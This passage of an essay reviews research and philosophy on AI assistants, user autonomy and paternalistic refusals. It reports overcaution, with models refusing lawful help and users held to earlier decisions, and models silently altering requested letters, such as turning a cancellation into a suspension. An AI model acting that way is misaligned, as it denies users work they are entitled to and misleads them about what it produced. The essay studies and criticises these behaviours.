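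In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. The classifier must therefore have flagged some actual value distortion in this sample, although it flagged none in the main one. Potential for distortion also became more common over the period, especially from about June 2025. The reason is unclear, because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

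Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people will rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. Selecting the responses it scored highest did not much change how often they were disempowering.

### How models word their refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models (counting reasoning modes as separate models), ranging from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited the developer's policy.

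When they refused, most models called the act or the user's intention wrong, harmful or illegal 55% to 91% of the time. Three older models, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, did so in only 4% to 11% of refusals and usually gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

Most of the prompts have little to do with the user's own autonomy, since they ask for help with things like violent crime, hate speech or invading someone's privacy. Only 15 of the 200 concerned suicide and self-harm. The models' replies to these were more sympathetic, but about 40% of the refusals still included a negative judgment of the request. Li and colleagues point out that people in this position often feel ashamed already, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. However, they studied only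 the wording of the replies, not its effect on users.

### Refusals in mental-health conversations

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people in the United States who used AI for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals about AI refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They did not test any models. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal, so the researchers also showed participants examples from news stories and Reddit, most of which came from people with complaints. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the psychological effect of the refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to the midpoint.

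The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One man was chatting about how alcohol tires him more as he gets older when the system told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about a prayer when it told her it couldn't break curses, which she had never thought it could. Another user was angry when ChatGPT urged him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

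A woman with a disability said that talking to chatbots saved her energy for the people she could be with. She said that giving up ChatGPT would not give her a full social calendar and would just leave her "more alone and more sad". She had thought about the arrangement and had reasons for it, though someone who knew only how often she used ChatGPT might call her dependent.

The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can be sure how a distressed person will interpret an AI's answer. They also thought the systems gave up too early. A clinician whose patient asked where to buy an illegal drug would want to find out what the patient hoped to get from it. One professional suggested letting users choose between two crisis services, to remind them that they can still make choices.

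### Requests to evade unjust rules

Pattison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests in which users explain themselves at the start and ask for help getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule is legitimate and fairly applied. In the others, there is good reason to break it, for example because it is unjust or because whoever made it had no right to. Some of these users are trying to escape the kind of power over their lives that Oshana describes. Including the controls, 67 cases involve rules made by families and 77 involve rules made by faith groups.

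The researchers tested the requests on 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models gave usable help in 4.2% of the control cases and 24.6% of the cases where the user had good reason to break the rule. They failed to help in the remaining 75.4% of those cases (14,650 of 19,430 responses). Many of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that did not.

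These numbers include deflections as well as outright refusals. If a tenant asks how to get round an unfair rule and the model explains how to challenge it legally, the response counts as unhelpful because she still can't do what she asked about. This fairly measures whether she got the help she wanted, but it may make the models seem more obstructive than they were.

Grok 4 helped most often, in 58.0% of the cases with a good reason to break the rule, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped in only 7.7% to 10.8% of the cases with a good reason. A GPT-5.4 model classified 57.5% of all responses in these cases as discussing whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a bad rule and refuse anyway, but their human reviewers found that the classifier overcounted such discussion. The classifier also labelled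 about 70% of unhelpful responses as mentioning some harm unrelated to the rule's authority, such as legal trouble for the user. This figure is probably too high too, but it suggests that many refusals were not based on the rule's authority alone.

### When the user changes her mind

An assistant can also obstruct a decision by holding the user to an earlier one. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing his removal of an employee, then made a decision that went against that discussion and asked for a letter or announcement to carry it out. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs and Claude in 4. Claude usually asked him to explain himself or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied every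 time.

The systems sometimes wrote the document without following the instruction. DeepSeek wrote 44 of its 45 documents but made unrequested changes to 29 of them, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory language. In another scenario, a founder decided to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained that email. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained one that announced a pause or delay instead. Claude withheld the email in all 15 of its runs, and GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of its 15. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could openly refuse here but could not alter the email without telling her.

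Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 people asked an AI assistant for a letter cancelling an investment. The assistant's replies were written in advance, and one group of 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of that group sent the letter. Some of them may have come to prefer a suspension, but 11 had said they still wanted to cancel.

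## May an AI withhold deference because of what a user asks for?

In Yang's experiment, most systems withheld or changed the founder's email because it went against what she had said earlier. An assistant could also withhold deference because of the request itself, if the user wants to put someone else in charge of her life. Deferring to a user means doing what she asks because the decision is hers. An assistant can withhold deference by refusing, or by doing something milder, such as asking her a question first. Most of the philosophers in this debate wrote about how people treat each other, so the three requests discussed here are invented, and the verdicts on them are inferences from what each theorist says about human cases.

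### Grounds for saying no

An assistant may decline because its help would hurt somebody else. In an example from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a user tells a bot to prepare and send phishing emails. The emails would cheat the people who receive them, so the bot should refuse even if the user has thought about the plan for years and endorses it completely.

The paper calls this case "conscientious objection", but people can also object in conscience to things that harm no third party. A calligrapher might refuse to write out wedding vows in which the bride promises to obey, while accepting that the bride means every word. Seana Shiffrin has given a similar defense of courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A court can decline to help one party exploit another without claiming that the weaker party was unable to decide for herself. It is unclear whether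 a chatbot can be unwilling in the calligrapher's sense, but the company that makes it certainly can be.

An assistant might instead withhold deference on the ground that the choice is not really the user's own, and only this ground depends on a theory of autonomy. Concern for the user's welfare is not a substitute for it, because people can make bad choices autonomously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains Joel Feinberg's view that when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, we may give her information or point out faulty reasoning, but we must respect her choice if she then makes it voluntarily. So anyone who rejects hard paternalism but wants to protect a user from her own decision has to argue that the decision is not autonomous.

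Users cannot always tell which reason lies behind a refusal. Li and colleagues' classification of refusals includes a "bare" type that gives no reason. A woman who asks for help obeying her husband and gets a bare refusal may assume that the system has judged her unfit to choose, even if the company only wanted to avoid the subject.

### Asking, informing, helping and refusing

Asking a question is the mildest way to withhold deference, since the user only has to send one more message. Informing her of a risk also leaves the decision with her. An assistant withholds more deference when it helps only in a reversible way, for instance by drafting a three-month trial of an arrangement she wanted to make permanent. Refusal obstructs her most. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that current methods treat safety and autonomy as an either/or choice and give little guidance on responses in between.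 It adds that overly restrictive systems lead people to give up or work around them, while systems that comply with everything neglect a duty of care.

Some researchers have tried to describe the middle ground. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) discusses an assistant that manages a person's brain data. If he wants to share the data with a company the assistant considers untrustworthy, it should warn him or suggest something less invasive, and go ahead if he shows that he understands. A sample rule in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, is more permissive, requiring the model only to point out any risks the user may have overlooked and then respect her choice. The rule calls withholding help because someone supposedly cannot handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". The difference matters to a user who has read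 the warning and doesn't want to discuss it, because the first approach seems to require her to show that she understood it.

Responses milder than refusal can still offend. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* gives the example of politely telling everyone in the queue at a McDonald's the nutritional facts about their food. A question can be worse than a refusal if the assistant asks it every time a woman mentions her husband.

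An AI also has to be open about reversible help, unlike some systems in Yang's experiments, which made unrequested changes. Yang points out that having the final choice about whether to use an AI's writing does not by itself give a person control over the action.

### Giving a partner control of the money

Nadia asks an assistant to draft a message telling her partner, Joel, that he can take control of her money. On a procedural account, the autonomy of her decision depends on whether she has thought about it and whether anyone has pressured her. She might be a recovering gambler who has learned not to trust herself with a bank card, in which case the arrangement would protect her self-government much as an advance directive does. The assistant can't tell any of this from her one-line request. But she is an adult asking for something lawful, so a procedural theorist would treat the decision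 as her own unless there were some sign of pressure or lack of thought.

On most strong accounts, whether her choice is autonomous also depends on her reason for it. If she is a gambler, she may not be relying on any false or oppressive norm. If she thinks women should not handle money, Stoljar, Superson and Charles would all deny that her choice is autonomous. On a weak account, the gambler's self-distrust need not be a problem, any more than it was for the woman who handed her accounts to her brother. It would be a problem if Joel had spent years telling her she was too stupid to read a bank statement.

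Oshana would ask what Joel could do to Nadia if she kept her money, and whether she could get it back later. The request is more troubling on Oshana's view than on the others, because the message may help create the dependence she objects to. Her view also gives the assistant reason to suggest that Nadia keep one bank account in her own name, or set a date to review the arrangement with Joel. A gambler might have good reason to reject the separate account, so the assistant should write the message Nadia asked for and offer these ideas as suggestions.

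Suppose Nadia adds that Joel will be furious if she hasn't sent the message by tonight. There is now good evidence that she is under pressure, and every account gives some reason to doubt her autonomy. But refusing to write the message could expose her to Joel's anger. The assistant should tell her where she can get help, and write the message if she still thinks sending it is safest.

Joel could also have typed the request himself on Nadia's phone. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role and do not represent several people with different aims and authority. An assistant would therefore tend to treat Joel's words as Nadia's. If it noticed that Joel was typing, it should refuse because of the harm to Nadia, and it would not need a theory of autonomy to justify refusing.

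### Rules for obeying a husband

Grace asks for ten rules to help her obey her husband better. Strong accounts are supposed to exclude this kind of choice, but the request doesn't show why she wants the rules. She and her husband could be a couple who enjoy playing at dominance and are otherwise equals, or she could be following her church's teaching or writing a novel. Superson and Charles would need to know what she believes about herself and about wives before they could say that she was not autonomous.

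Grace's request is, if anything, evidence that she passes Frankfurt's test. Someone who asks for a meal plan usually wants to act on her wish to eat well, and Grace apparently wants to act on her wish to obey. The word "better" also suggests that part of her resists, and Frankfurt would ask whether she backs the wish wholeheartedly. A procedural theorist could therefore have the assistant ask what she finds hard about obeying. Weak accounts also give it a reason to ask, because the answer may show how she regards herself. "I get everything wrong" may suggest that she thinks poorly of herself in a way that "We agreed on this and I keep forgetting" does not.

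On Westlund's account, the question also lets Grace show that she is autonomous by being ready to answer for her commitment. But Westlund does not require her to answer everyone, and a chatbot she opened for help with a list seems closer to a nosy tourist than to her sister. So if she ignores the question and repeats her request, the assistant has learned very little about her autonomy.

A socio-relational theorist would look at the effects of the rules. A rule that Grace cooks what her husband likes doesn't make it harder for her to stop. A rule that she gives him her passport, or never sees her sister without permission, could make it hard for her to leave. An assistant could write the first kind of rule and openly decline to write the second. It would be judging the content of the rules, but only for their effect on her ability to change her mind.

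Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes paternalists who judge a person mistaken by a standard from her own outlook, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, from those who use some other standard. If Grace said last week that keeping her independence mattered more to her than anything else, the assistant can remind her of that, relying on her own values as procedural theorists usually do. If it objected that wives should not obey their husbands, it would be relying on a value she may never have held.

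### When the assistant is the one obeyed

Owen asks his AI assistant, which has access to his calendar, email and bank account, to make all his decisions from now on, including what he eats, whom he sees and whether he changes jobs. The assistant would then play the role that Joel and Grace's husband play in the other cases.

One difference is that declining no longer keeps Owen from someone else's help. A friend can refuse to run Owen's life because she doesn't want the job, without thinking he is confused, and a developer can decide that its product should not do it. Unwillingness is therefore a stronger ground for declining here than in Nadia's or Grace's case, where the company would only be supplying some text.

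The assistant also has much better evidence about Owen's circumstances than about Nadia's, because it is part of them. It cannot tell whether Joel would let Nadia have her money back, but its developer can make sure that Owen can reverse any decision at any time. On Oshana's account, this would make his position more like Helen's than like a slave's. Yet if Owen no longer knows what he likes after two years, his freedom to switch the assistant off may do as little for him as the freedom to leave does for Bales's servants.

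Procedural accounts can explain part of this concern. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person is disempowered if he loses skills he needs to see the world accurately, sense what matters to him, or act on it. Losing other skills need not disempower him, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Owen can hand over his grocery list without much risk to the skills he needs, but probably not every decision about friends and work. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) similarly argues that there is a tipping point. It considers the argument that people should stop driving because machines do it better, but warns that if AI also decides whom we date, what work we do and where we live, we no longer command our own lives.

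Suppose the assistant knows Owen's values so well that it chooses better for him than he would. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) imagines that he is about to break his diet when his son takes the dessert away. The son makes Enoch's life fit his deep commitments more closely, but deprives him of the final say. Owen's assistant could similarly give him more nonalienation and less sovereignty. Valdman, whom Enoch cites, denies that anything like sovereignty is valuable, and on that view Owen might lose nothing. Enoch disagrees, and adds that full autonomy also requires the right connection between nonalienation and sovereignty. If Owen's life fits his values only because the assistant arranged it, that connection seems to be missing, even if he could have overruled the assistant.

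The accounts that give the strongest grounds for condemning Grace's request give weaker grounds for condemning Owen's. No oppressive norm requires men to obey software, so Charles's condition does not exclude Owen's choice, though he hands over far more than Grace does. A rule against giving up autonomy might exclude it, depending on whether a revocable surrender counts as giving autonomy up. On weak accounts, it would matter whether Owen thinks he is incapable of deciding or is only tired of it. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) raises a different worry about self-respect. It argues that chatbots imitate human speech but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires, and that people who use them may violate their own dignity. This worry applies better to users who call a chatbot "Master" than to Owen, who may think of his assistant as an elaborate timetable.

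Owen might not be deferring to anyone, because practical deference in Garnett's sense is deference to someone's desires, and an assistant may have none. But the assistant's decisions would partly reflect what its developer trained it to favour, so Owen might be deferring to a company without realising it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) point out in *The Intercepted Self* that a human assistant has his own position in the world, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's context. By acting for the user, it also helps to make that context. So whenever Owen reconsiders the arrangement, the assistant will already have partly shaped the life in which he does so.

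If an assistant accepts part of this role, it ought to take on duties that come with it. In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, Hinchman and Westlund argue that a trustworthy person takes a "custodial" attitude to the autonomy of those who trust her. She does not leave it entirely to them to notice evidence that she is unreliable. Perhaps no machine can have this attitude, but a developer can build in some of the behaviour. The assistant could plan Owen's meals, tell him when its earlier advice turned out badly, and recommend, with reasons, whether he should resign, but leave him to send the letter.

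### What the accounts need and what an assistant can see

| Account | What it asks about the user | What a conversation may show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Has she reflected, and would she reject her wish if she knew its history? | The reasons she gives and any change of mind | Her upbringing, and pressure she doesn't mention |
| Strong | Is what she wants, or the norm behind it, servile or oppressive? | What she asks for | Often, the belief that moves her |
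| Weak | Does she trust and value herself? | How she talks about herself | Whether she is joking, in a bad mood, or always like this |
| Socio-relational | Could she refuse, or leave later? | Threats or money troubles that she mentions | What the other person would actually do |

Judging autonomy by the content of a request is easy, but that is no evidence that strong accounts are true. Developers may be tempted to do it because content is the one thing an assistant can always see, and a filter can detect the word "obey" far more easily than it can find out why Grace wrote it. Such a filter would misapply most strong accounts, because they make the verdict depend on a belief. It would also repeat the mistake that Sperry finds in theorists who generalise about women without following their reasoning. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints passages of Anthropic's constitution that tell Claude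 to avoid misidentifying a request as harmful because of "superficial features".

Developers could try to collect better evidence. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from what they do on their devices. It warns that others could use the system for surveillance or persuasion, and that people may feel uncomfortable when it draws deep or critical conclusions about them. A system that watched Grace for a month might judge her self-respect more accurately, but it would intrude on her far more than asking her a question would.

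*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) instead scores possible replies by weighing helpfulness and support for autonomy against the risks of dependency and coercion, and also counts overprotection as a failure. This could make an assistant choose its words more carefully. But it does not settle whether a reply that helps Grace obey supports or undermines her autonomy, because the philosophers disagree on that question.

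Even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many people. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for rules like Grace's are not choosing autonomously. A system that recognises 80% of them, and wrongly flags 20% of the others, will flag 80 people correctly and 180 by mistake. Asking a brief question would take those 180 people a few seconds, but refusing would deny them the help they wanted because the system misjudged them.

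### May it refuse?

The best argument for withholding help starts from the fact that declining does not force anyone to do anything. Grace can still write the rules herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an act or omission as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, and it describes some omissions as hard to classify. For example, a father who doubts that his daughter can manage money leaves her share to a sibling, to spend in her interest. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is not obvious that he interfered with her. Grace has no obvious claim on a company's help in becoming less independent either. And, like Ruth's surgeon, a company may need less evidence to decline a request than to override a choice.

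Cornell replies that paternalism can be wrong without coercion. He thinks it is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the other person cannot judge what is good for her. A refusal can imply this as clearly as a ban. He adds that the insult depends on context, so a single intervention by a loving spouse may be harmless. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, deny that closeness makes such acts less wrong, even if it brings better knowledge of the person. Neither view excuses an assistant, because a chatbot that met Grace five minutes ago is hardly close to her, and on Bengtson and Midtgaard's view closeness would be no excuse anyway.

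A defender of refusal can answer that what an act expresses depends on the reasons available for it, as Cornell himself says. If a company tells everyone that it does not write rules for obeying a spouse, it passes no judgment on Grace. This is a fair defence, but it relies on the company's unwillingness and gives up the claim that her choice is not autonomous. The company may still have to explain why its assistant will write a novice monk's timetable or a recruit's drill but not rules for obeying a spouse.

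The other main objection concerns scale. If one friend refuses to help Grace, she can ask another who sees things differently. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025, according to a figure cited by Sharma and colleagues, and a rule in such a system applies one company's values to all of them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) observes that refusals carry moral judgments that developers built in or systems learned. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define human flourishing, whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. Christman's concerns about the state seem relevant to a company with this much influence, even though it cannot tax or imprison anyone. Users also cannot always rely on finding a more helpful system, since most of the models Pattison and colleagues tested usually failed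 to help people get round even bad rules.

As a defender of refusal might point out, compliance is also a policy, and a system that writes rules of obedience for anyone who asks will also influence millions of marriages. But complying leaves the judgment about each marriage to the person in it. A refusal treats Grace and the novelist alike, even though they could use the same ten rules for different purposes.

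This answer does not work for Owen. If millions of people asked the same assistant to decide where they live and whom they marry, and it complied, one company's values would govern all their lives. The objection from scale therefore counts against refusing Nadia and Grace, but in favour of refusing much of what Owen wants.
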